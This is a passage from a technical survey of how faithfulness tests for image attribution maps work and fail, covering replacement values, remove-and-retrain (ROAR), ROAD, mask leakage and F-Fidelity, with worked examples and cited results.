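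Schinagl and colleagues present further results as evidence that AHA has not merely adapted to its training objective. AHA ranked first on a variant of the deletion test with a different replacement method, and second on one that accounts for the size of the scores. But both tests also remove or restore features in order of importance, so they closely resemble the objective. AHA's maps also matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects well, which makes them more plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful.

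A good part of the score on these tests may come from outlining the main object precisely, since maps made for one network can outscore maps optimised for the network being tested. Schinagl and colleagues took maps from an AHA explainer trained for one vision transformer, ViT-B/32, and scored them on another, ViT-B/16. The insertion area minus the deletion area was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for the explainer trained on ViT-B/16 itself. MDA, a competing method that optimises the same two tests separately for each image, scored 0.624 even though it had access to ViT-B/16. Schinagl and colleagues interpret the result more favourably, as a sign that AHA transfers well because accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar evidence.

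Without refinement, AHA does not run the classifier when it draws a map for a chosen class. It would therefore fail a weight-randomisation test, because the map would not change until someone retrained the explainer. In a related experiment, Schinagl and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 on pictures of sunglasses with a white circle added, so that it learned to rely on the circle, but kept the old explainer. The unrefined map still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Refinement, which uses the retrained classifier, gradually moved the emphasis to the circle.

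## The choice of replacement value

When pixels are removed from an image, the model's output can fall because the model has lost evidence or because the altered image is unlike the training data. The deletion curve alone does not show how much each cause contributes.

The second effect can be large enough for a random control to score better than established methods. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) ran a deletion test with black pixels for 14 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. A map of random noise had an average deletion area of 0.302, where lower is better. Grad-CAM had 0.310, and seven other methods also did worse than noise. The scores varied widely between combinations, but a map that contains no information should still score clearly worse than established methods.

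The shape of the removed area may explain this. Deleting pixels in the order ranked by a noise map scatters black specks over the whole image, which may disrupt a network more than the compact region blacked out when Grad-CAM ranks them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also included a random ranking in its deletion tests and concluded that both the lost information and the isolation of the remaining pixels lower the output.

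The choice of replacement value matters even when no input is out of distribution. For example, the three-feature model f = 0.6·min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4·x₃ is a formula with no training data. At (1, 1, 1), replacing both x₁ and x₂ with 0 lowers the output by 0.6. Replacing them with 0.5 changes nothing, because their sum is then 1, which still reaches the cap. The replacement value therefore defines what it means for a feature to be absent. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) makes the same point about the reference input of integrated gradients.

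### What each replacement removes and adds

Most replacements fit the formula

x̃ = (1 − M)·x + M·r

where M is 1 at the removed pixels and 0 elsewhere, and r is the replacement. *IBO* (2024), which proposes inpainting for microscope images of tissue, writes blurring in this form, with r a blurred copy of the image.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | All detail and colour in the region | A hard outline, and a patch that may resemble a real dark object |
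| Mean colour of the dataset | All detail and colour in the region | A less glaring patch, still with an outline |
| Blur | Fine detail | Broad shapes and colours remain |
| Random noise | Detail and colour | A texture that photographs rarely contain |
| Part of another training image | The link between the region and its surroundings | Realistic content that may be evidence for another class |
| Inpainting from the surrounding pixels | Details that the surroundings do not predict | Plausible content that may restore the evidence |

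"Zero" can refer to either of the first two rows. It is black in raw pixel values, but many programs first subtract the dataset's mean colour, so zero then represents that colour.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) distinguishes two ways of sampling the missing features. One can draw them from their marginal distribution, which ignores the remaining features, or from their conditional distribution, which takes those features into account. Suppose a bank's records contain income and income tax, and a test removes income. A marginal draw may pair a large tax bill with a tiny income, producing a customer unlike any in the data. A conditional draw picks an income consistent with the tax bill, so the record stays realistic, but the test removes little information about income.

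Simpler replacements can also leave information in the image. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring the removed segments of an image. Filling each segment with its own mean colour hid less from the model than filling them all with the same colour, whichever colour that was. The difference was larger for smaller segments, which are already more uniform.

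Inpainting can also fail when most of the image is missing. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found artefacts in images filled in by a generative network after 90% of the pixels were removed, and used noisy linear interpolation instead. Avoiding visible artefacts does not guarantee a sound test. With simple inpainting, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reported that the curve for integrated gradients fell fastest at first and then stalled, a pattern it associates with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network.

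Blücher and colleagues propose measuring how reliable a replacement is by removing random patches and averaging the model's probability for the original class. This score varied far more with the type of replacement (a typical spread of 0.188) than with the number of patches (0.074), the model (0.055) or the patches' shape (0.037). The model still mattered, as a ResNet-50 trained with elaborate image augmentation recognised the right class even when mean-coloured patches covered much of the photograph, while the standard ResNet-50 did much worse. A person could not have predicted this difference by looking at the altered image. However, a high score can also mean that the replacement removed little, since an untouched image would score highest.

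### Rankings that follow the replacement

In one example from Blücher and colleagues, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods when the test removed the most important features first and replaced them with content from training images. It ranked last when a diffusion model filled the gaps with realistic generated content instead. When the test removed the least important features first, integrated gradients ranked last with the training images and first with the diffusion model.

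In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests for over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. They used 11 replacements, including fixed colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much between replacements that an evaluator could choose one to favour a particular method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that rankings can be manipulated through seemingly innocent settings, and recommends ranking methods across many settings.

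Picard and colleagues show that the problem already exists for linear models. If f(x) = w·x + b, replacing feature i with rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ·(xᵢ − rᵢ)

In a linear model, replacing feature i with the value r_i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − r_i), where w_i is the feature's weight and x_i is its original value. These drops add up, so the best deletion order starts with the largest. Integrated gradients gives each feature this same score when its reference input is r, so it then gets the best possible deletion score on every linear model. With r = 0, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE also produce this order.

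Take f = x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 0.5), where the output is 2.5.

| Replacement | Drop from removing x₁ | Drop from removing x₂ | Best feature to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | x₂ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | x₁ |
| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | x₁ |

Integrated gradients with a reference input of zeros ranks x₂ first. It wins the test in the first row and loses the other two, although the model and the map are the same in all three.

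Picard and colleagues also consider adding noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad then give the best deletion order, but their proof gets the direction wrong. The noise averages 0.5, so in the example it raises the output on average by 0.5 when added to x₁ and by 1.5 when added to x₂. Starting with x₂, which the gradient ranks first, therefore gives the larger deletion area and the worse score. Their broader point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when noise is added, but on the weights times the inputs when features are replaced with zeros.

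In a deep network, matching the reference input to the replacement value is less certain to help. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) replaced patches with zeros and correlated the drops in output with the attribution scores. Integrated gradients scored 0.196 with a matching reference input of zeros and 0.255 with one of random noise. RISE scored higher with the matching input, at 0.131 for zeros and 0.065 for noise. A benchmark that tries only one reference input per method can therefore underrate a method because that input suits it poorly.

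### The trade-off and a model-dependent remedy

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information while keeping the image on distribution. They measured removal by how far the network's class scores fell as the replacement covered more of the image. They measured how far the altered image was off distribution by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures, and those that removed more information generally moved the images further off distribution. For most of the replacements they checked, the network still confidently predicted some class when the replacement filled the whole image.

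On the ResNet-50, insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings. But about 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to normal ones. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion favors whichever map soonest produces an image similar to those the network was trained on. If so, the stable ranking mainly reflects how the network responds to off-distribution images.

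Blücher and colleagues proposed a different solution, subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, and reported consistent rankings across 40 combinations of settings. Subtraction does not make the altered images any more like normal ones, however. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and the rankings still changed. They attribute the disagreement to Blücher and colleagues' choice of replacements, which removed relatively little information.

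Some researchers reject inpainting as a general solution. Suppose a classifier identifies a husky by the snow behind it. A perturbation test guided by a faithful attribution map removes the snow, but the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the faithful map scores badly. Removing the dog instead might even add snow. Conditional replacements such as inpainting are therefore least suitable for exposing a shortcut in the background.

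Their remedy is to generate a separate replacement image for each model. The image should produce activations as close as possible to zero in the layer just before the output, so that only the constants of the last layer determine the class scores. To keep it from turning into arbitrary noise, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average, A, and adjust only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns fall:

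φ* = argmin ‖h(F⁻¹(A·e^{iφ}))‖²

Here h is the network up to the second-to-last layer, and F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into an image. The same replacement image is then used for every photograph, so it cannot restore the snow.

This replacement achieved a better trade-off than the others, partly because the optimisation directly targets low activations. It is less clear whether it makes rankings more accurate, because a deletion test pastes in only parts of the image. The whole image is neutral for the network, but a part of it placed next to a husky's head may not be. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image.

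### A case study on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared replacements on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Its "black" and "white" values were far outside the range of intensities in the 116 test scans. It also tested the lowest intensity in each scan and attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's computation.

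The table gives deletion areas for a random control and three attribution methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which determine how patches exchange information. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
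| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random control by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did worse than random. Each area is an average over the three classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so a model that gave the same output for every scan would score 1/3. The random control scored close to that, at 0.355, so black patches apparently removed most of the model's response to the scan, whatever order they were added in. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random control by 0.176.

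Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, which never differ by more than 0.010 and have overlapping confidence intervals. It is more convincing that the gap to the random control can nearly disappear when the replacement changes. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking as the most principled form of removal, but it works only for transformers, and a transformer trained on complete scans may respond oddly when patches are missing.

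They list the size of the removed regions and the choice between the predicted and the true class as other factors that affect the results, but they did not vary either. The choice of class could matter here, because the classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans. If it wrongly predicts "benign", removing the evidence for that prediction lowers the score for "benign" and may raise the score for "malignant". A map that explains the predicted class should be tested on the score for that class.

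Poolpol and colleagues tested maps that do not refer to a particular class. Attention weights give one map for all three classes, so they averaged the gradient-based maps over the classes, using absolute gradients, to make the two comparable. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention weights. They infer that some of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from access to class information rather than from the explanation mechanism. That advantage is still legitimate, because someone who asks why the model predicted "malignant" needs class information.

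### Changing every pixel slightly

Another problem with long removal sequences is that the attribution map describes the original image, while the late steps evaluate very different ones. Hesse and colleagues ran a deletion test in 32 steps and found that integrated gradients and gradient times input did better with absolute values than with signed scores. When they recomputed the maps after every step, the signed versions became the best methods in the test. Changing the image much less is one way to avoid both outdated maps and blank patches.

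Nieradzik and colleagues move each pixel by just one of its 256 brightness levels, in the direction that most increases the classification loss L:

δ = ε·sign(∂L/∂x), with ε = 1/255

This is a standard adversarial attack, and it changes the predicted class on most images. The rest of the procedure works like an insertion test that starts from the fully altered image, so a larger area under the curve is better.

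The random map came last and an edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations of dataset and network. In the deletion test, the random map came last in only two combinations and the edge detector second to last in three. The rankings were also more consistent across combinations than in the deletion test, with an average rank correlation of 0.466 against 0.236, though insertion into a blurred image reached 0.432. SmoothGrad had the highest average score (0.562), followed by plain gradients (0.544).

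This result was largely predictable. For such small changes, restoring pixel i alters the loss by about

ε·|∂L/∂xᵢ|

so the best order is close to a ranking by the size of the gradient. The test therefore measures local sensitivity. In the three-feature model at (1, 1, 1), the gradient for x₁ and x₂ is 0, so the attack leaves them alone and the test has nothing to say about their joint contribution of 0.6.

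Nieradzik and colleagues also cite the smooth, steadily rising curves as evidence that the images stay on distribution, but the attack chooses each change to raise the loss, so undoing a change should usually lower it. They note that many other patterns of equally small changes, such as darkening every pixel by one level, do not affect the output. An image can have a normal brightness histogram and still contain a pattern that is quite unusual for the network.

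Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) proposed a test in *EvalAttAI* that removes no pixels. They shift each pixel slightly in proportion to its attribution score and record the fall in accuracy. Plain gradients performed best, as they had expected, but a test based on tiny changes favours the gradient by design.

### Training the model for one missing patch

Hesse and colleagues keep the removal but make it familiar to the model. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the classifier, replacing one random patch with zeros in half of the training images. In the test they remove each patch in turn from the complete image, record the drop in the class score, and compare the drops with the attribution summed over each patch:

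score = average over images of ρ( Σ eᵢ over patch m , f(x) − f(x without patch m) )

where ρ is the Spearman correlation over the 16 patches. They call this the in-domain single-deletion score. One fine-tuned model serves for all attribution methods. The missing patch is random, so its position carries no information about the class.

The effect of fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how much unfamiliarity with blank patches contributes. Before fine-tuning, removing the most damaging patch from each image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 41.9%. After fine-tuning, it lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 54.0%. The drop shrank from 34 to 23 percentage points, or by about a third. Some of that reduction may reflect a new ability to use other evidence rather than familiarity with blank patches.

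Fine-tuning also changed the order of the leading methods. Grad-CAM led integrated gradients with a noise reference by 0.342 to 0.261 without fine-tuning, but integrated gradients led by 0.255 to 0.236 with it. The ranking barely depended on the replacement value, provided that the fine-tuning used the same one. The ranking for zeros had a correlation of 0.99 with that for noise and 0.96 with that for blur. Rankings were also fairly stable between 4 and 16 patches (a correlation of 0.93) and between 16 and 64 (0.90). They were much more stable than those Picard and colleagues found for deletion, but fine-tuning may not be the only reason, because removing one patch is a much milder change than removing them all.

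However, the test evaluates the fine-tuned model instead of the original. Hesse and colleagues argue that the two are similar because their probabilities for the target class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. That is reassuring for comparing methods, but less so for an auditor who has to explain a particular decision by the original model. The score also ignores where the attribution falls within a patch. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

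Removing one patch at a time cannot detect redundancy either. In the three-feature model, the drops from single removals are (0, 0, 0.4). A map that correctly scores each feature by what it is worth alone, (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), would have a correlation of −1 with those drops. The same limitation probably helps BagNet-33, a network that builds its output from small local patches, because the patches contribute nearly independently and single removals therefore describe it well. BagNet-33 scored 0.797, compared with 0.255 for the best general-purpose method on a ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because, they argue, only the model itself is an exact explanation, and there is no single correct answer to how simple an approximation should be.

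## Retraining after removal, and information that leaks through the mask

If a model has never seen images with pieces missing, one can train a new model on such images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

### Remove and retrain

ROAR has four steps.

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
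2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

A larger drop in accuracy means a better attribution map. The training and test images have the same kind of gaps, so the new network can learn to treat mean-coloured pixels as uninformative.

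Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet-50 on three sets of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They tested 18 variants of attribution methods and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and removes the rest. This took 540 altered datasets and 2,700 training runs, which few groups have the computing resources for. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR results only for the small images of CIFAR-10, where testing eight methods at five fractions with three repeats already took 120 runs.

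In the random control, removing 90% of the pixels cut the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to it, since the remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most of them.

Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

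The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks after the removal of 90% of the pixels, in per cent. Lower is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random control | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
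| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random control. Hooker and colleagues say this held for every fraction of pixels removed, although their own figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of random at 10%, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still. After the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed, a retrained network got 65.0% on Birdsnap, within two points of the accuracy on complete images. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, both close relatives of SmoothGrad, clearly beat the random control. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

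Part of the poor result probably comes from the signs of the scores. The rankings ran from the most positive score to the most negative, so the last 10% of pixels left in the image were those with the most negative scores. These pixels may also strongly affect the model's output, in which case the test left some of the most influential pixels in place. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, which removes the signs, all three did better than random, but only slightly. The worse-than-random result therefore applies to the signed rankings.

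### When another feature carries the same information

Suppose a dataset has two identical columns, x₁ and x₂, either of which determines the label, and the model is f = x₁. The faithful map is (1, 0). ROAR removes x₁ and trains a new model, which learns to use x₂ and is as accurate as before, so x₁ looks unimportant even though f relies on nothing else. The wrong map, (0, 1), gets exactly the same score. An ordinary deletion test would distinguish the two maps, because only changes to x₁ affect the output of f.

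Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't, the features may have been uninformative or redundant. They recommend removing several different fractions, because a sudden late drop in accuracy points to a set of redundant features. In the two-column example, accuracy drops once both columns are removed, in either order, so the test can detect the redundancy but not which column the model used.

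The problem is worse when one feature is more predictive than the other, because a wrong map can then score better than a faithful one. Suppose x₁ predicts the label with 95% accuracy and x₂ with 90%, but the network has learned to rely on x₂ alone, perhaps because it is easier to learn. Removing x₂, as the faithful map indicates, forces the new network to use x₁, and accuracy rises to 95%. Removing x₁ leaves accuracy at 90%, so a map that wrongly names x₁ gets the better score. The test could fail in the same way on the wolf classifier that relies on snow, because a new network trained on images without the snow may learn to recognise wolves.

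ROAR thus measures what information the data contain as well as what the model uses. Gevaert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark for this reason, arguing that it can only assess data-specific attributions, whereas the methods they were comparing explain a particular model. I think "only" goes slightly too far,

 because a network and its retrained replacement will often use many of the same features.

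The obvious fix is to compute a new map after each round of retraining, which Hooker and colleagues recommend for models that ignore some of their inputs. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) applies this to text as Recursive ROAR. In the two-column example, a faithful method would highlight x₂ in the second map, so both columns would be removed quickly. The procedure may still miss redundant words when it removes several at once, and removing one at a time would take too many training runs. It also evaluates a method's maps for a series of new models, so it is weak evidence about any one map of the original model. For language models, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) replaces repeated retraining with a single round of training on masked text.

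### Masks that reveal the class

A second side effect of retraining is mask leakage, in which the shape or position of the removed region gives away the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task with two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good map highlights the object, so ROAR paints over it. The new network never sees an object, but it can classify every image by checking which side has the painted patch. Accuracy stays at 100%, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

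In the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels, leakage can give bad maps high scores. A map could rank pixels so that removal starts at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained network would then learn the class from the shape of the mask and reach perfect accuracy, even though the map doesn't identify which pixels matter.

To measure this leakage, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images. A retrained network could therefore be nearly as accurate as the original using only the locations of the removed pixels.

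They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side bounds the best accuracy a retrained network can reach. For two equally likely classes, that accuracy is at least (1 + I)/2, so at 0.5 bits it is at least 75%, and it cannot exceed about 89%. The first term on the right is what the filled-in image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second term is what the mask reveals on its own, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled-in image.

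In the left-right task, the class carries one bit of information. With a painted patch, the pixel values add nothing once the mask is known, the mask reveals the full bit, and the mask adds nothing once the image is known, because it is visible there. The sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling were undetectable, the mask would still depend on the class, but the network couldn't recover it from the image. The image would then reveal nothing about the class, and knowing the mask as well would add the full bit, so the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

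### ROAD

Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps in a way that is hard to detect. Their noisy linear imputation sets each removed pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages. A small network trained to find filled pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with the mean colour, and many more when they were filled with this method.

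The effect on CIFAR-10 was large. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, and measured the correlation between the two rankings.

| Comparison of rankings on CIFAR-10 | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
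| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Leakage can explain the disagreement in the first row. It keeps the retrained network accurate, which lowers a map's score when the important pixels are removed first and raises it when they are removed last. With the mean colour, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other, but with linear imputation it was the best in both. Leakage cannot explain the second row, because a network that isn't retrained cannot learn to use the information in the masks. The improvement there most likely comes from images that more closely resemble the ones the network was trained on.

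The last two rows support skipping retraining altogether. The procedure that does this, linear imputation with the original network, is called ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also avoids the redundancy problem of retraining, because it trains no new network that could learn to use substitutes for the removed features.

The results on Food 101 are less encouraging. Retraining still made little difference to the rankings, with correlations of 0.81 in both removal orders. But ROAD's agreement between the two orders was −0.03, down from 0.32 with the mean colour and no retraining. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves were very close together, so small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, which is right, since the two orders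 test necessity and sufficiency. But for the same reason, the high agreement on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that ROAD's rankings are correct.

### A preference for blurry maps

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random controls on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels, the other a single random rectangle of the same area. With half of each image removed, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28.2% for rectangles. With 90% removed, they reached 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither control uses any information about the model, so the shape of the removed area alone can greatly change accuracy after retraining.

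This makes the good results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread widely over the image. Their random control also removed scattered pixels, which makes it much easier to beat. Results from CUB-200 and Birdsnap are not directly comparable because the datasets differ, but removing a rectangle might have been a more demanding control.

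Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps themselves, either with a Gaussian filter or by giving each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. Across three datasets, nine maps and three fractions, the Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The neighbourhood filter improved them in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own method's maps raised their ROAR score to Grad-CAM's level.

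Song and colleagues argue that, by the data processing inequality, a filter that sees only the map cannot add information about the model. They conclude that a better ROAR score does not prove that a map is more informative. That follows, but it does not show that the scores are wrong. Reversing an upside-down ranking also adds no information, yet it makes the ranking much better, and blurring could similarly make a map more accurate by averaging out noise. The comparison of the two random controls is stronger evidence of a bias, because there was no signal for the block shape to recover.

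### Explanations that encode the prediction

Leakage can arise by accident from where objects appear, but *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can also produce it systematically. The paper studies methods in which one network, the selector, chooses a few features of each input, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the class from those features. Training the two together favors any selection that helps the predictor, including one in which the choice of features itself encodes the class.

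One such method, L2X, classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. No single pixel's value contains that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the class in the position of the pixel it chose, for instance one position for a 3 and another for a 7. Jethani and colleagues prove that, when the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features selects at most one feature. ROAR would not detect this encoding, because a new network trained on the same masked images can learn it too.

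Their remedy, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on inputs with random gaps. For each training example, a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, and the evaluator q learns to predict the label from whatever is left by maximising

E[log q(y | m(x, r))]

where r is the random mask and m(x, r) the masked input. The masks have nothing to do with the class, so the evaluator has no code to learn. One then gives it the features that the explanation selected and measures its accuracy. REAL-X, an explanation method by the same researchers, trains its predictor in this way from the start.

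| Method | MNIST accuracy with its own predictor | MNIST accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, accuracy on the ten-digit task fell almost to chance. On chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, where guessing would give about 50%.

A selector can also leave out a feature that matters. In one artificial dataset, the sign of x₁₁ determines whether each label depends on x₁ and x₂ or on x₃ to x₆. A selector trained jointly with the predictor does not need to select x₁₁, because the predictor can infer which rule to apply from which group was selected. L2X selected x₁₁ in only 24% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

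EVAL-X is less reliable when an explanation selects very few features. During training, each of the 784 pixels is kept with probability one half, so the evaluator is almost never trained on images with fewer than 350 pixels, and an image with one pixel left is very different from its training data. This could explain some of L2X's drop to 11.4%, though a single pixel could never have supported anything near 96%. Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with models trained separately for each subset of features and found similar results, but training a separate model for every subset of 784 pixels is infeasible. EVAL-X also learns from the true labels, so it measures how much the selected features reveal about the label. Testing an explanation of a particular model would require training the evaluator on that model's outputs instead.

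### Fine-tuning once and removing less

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the original model once, on inputs with up to a fraction β of the features removed at random, and limits how much the test removes. The random masks don't depend on any attribution method, so all methods can share one fine-tuned model and none can leak the class into it.

In the test, they take the s highest-scoring of d features but remove only a random part R of them. The score is

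F⁺ = average over inputs of [1 if f(x) is correct, else 0] − P(f(x without R) is correct)

where the size of R is the smaller of α·s and β·d. A higher value is better. Suppose there are 1,000 features, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. For s = 100 the test removes 50 features. For s = 400 it would remove 200, but the limit is 100. The altered inputs therefore never have larger gaps than those the model saw during fine-tuning. A companion score, F⁻, removes a random part of the low-scoring features in the same way, and there a lower value is better.

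Zheng and colleagues checked the test itself on maps whose correct order they knew. They made these maps by replacing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each map from an established method with noise. A good test should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The table gives the rank correlation between the test's ranking and that order when the test removes important features, averaged over sizes s from 5% to 95% of the input.

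| Images and starting map | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the noisiest maps best. Mask leakage may be the reason, since a clean Grad-CAM mask follows the object's outline and could reveal its class, while noise breaks up that outline. A general preference for blurry maps would have produced the opposite ranking, so that bias cannot hold for every dataset and method. All four tests recovered the correct order on both image datasets when they removed unimportant features instead.

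R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random part of the selected features, but without fine-tuning or the limit β. It matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement over plain removal seems to come from removing less. Fine-tuning and β mattered for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 and for Boiler, which contains sensor recordings of mechanical faults. On Boiler, when the tests removed unimportant features, the correlation was 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On film-review sentences, plain removal was already perfect.

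Recovering these orders is fairly easy because the six maps are versions of one map, with large steps in noise between them. But a user usually wants to compare different methods, whose maps also differ in shape and in what they measure. The known order also depends on the starting map being good. If that map highlighted the wrong pixels, adding noise would not necessarily make it worse.

Zheng and colleagues also use the score to estimate how many features matter. Suppose the c most influential features are equally important and the explanation ranks them first. As s grows towards c, the test removes more of them, and F⁺ rises. Once s exceeds c and the limit fixes the number removed, the test draws the same number of features from a larger pool and removes fewer of the influential ones, so F⁺ falls. The turning point therefore indicates c. The proof assumes clearly separated levels of importance,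 which real images may not have.

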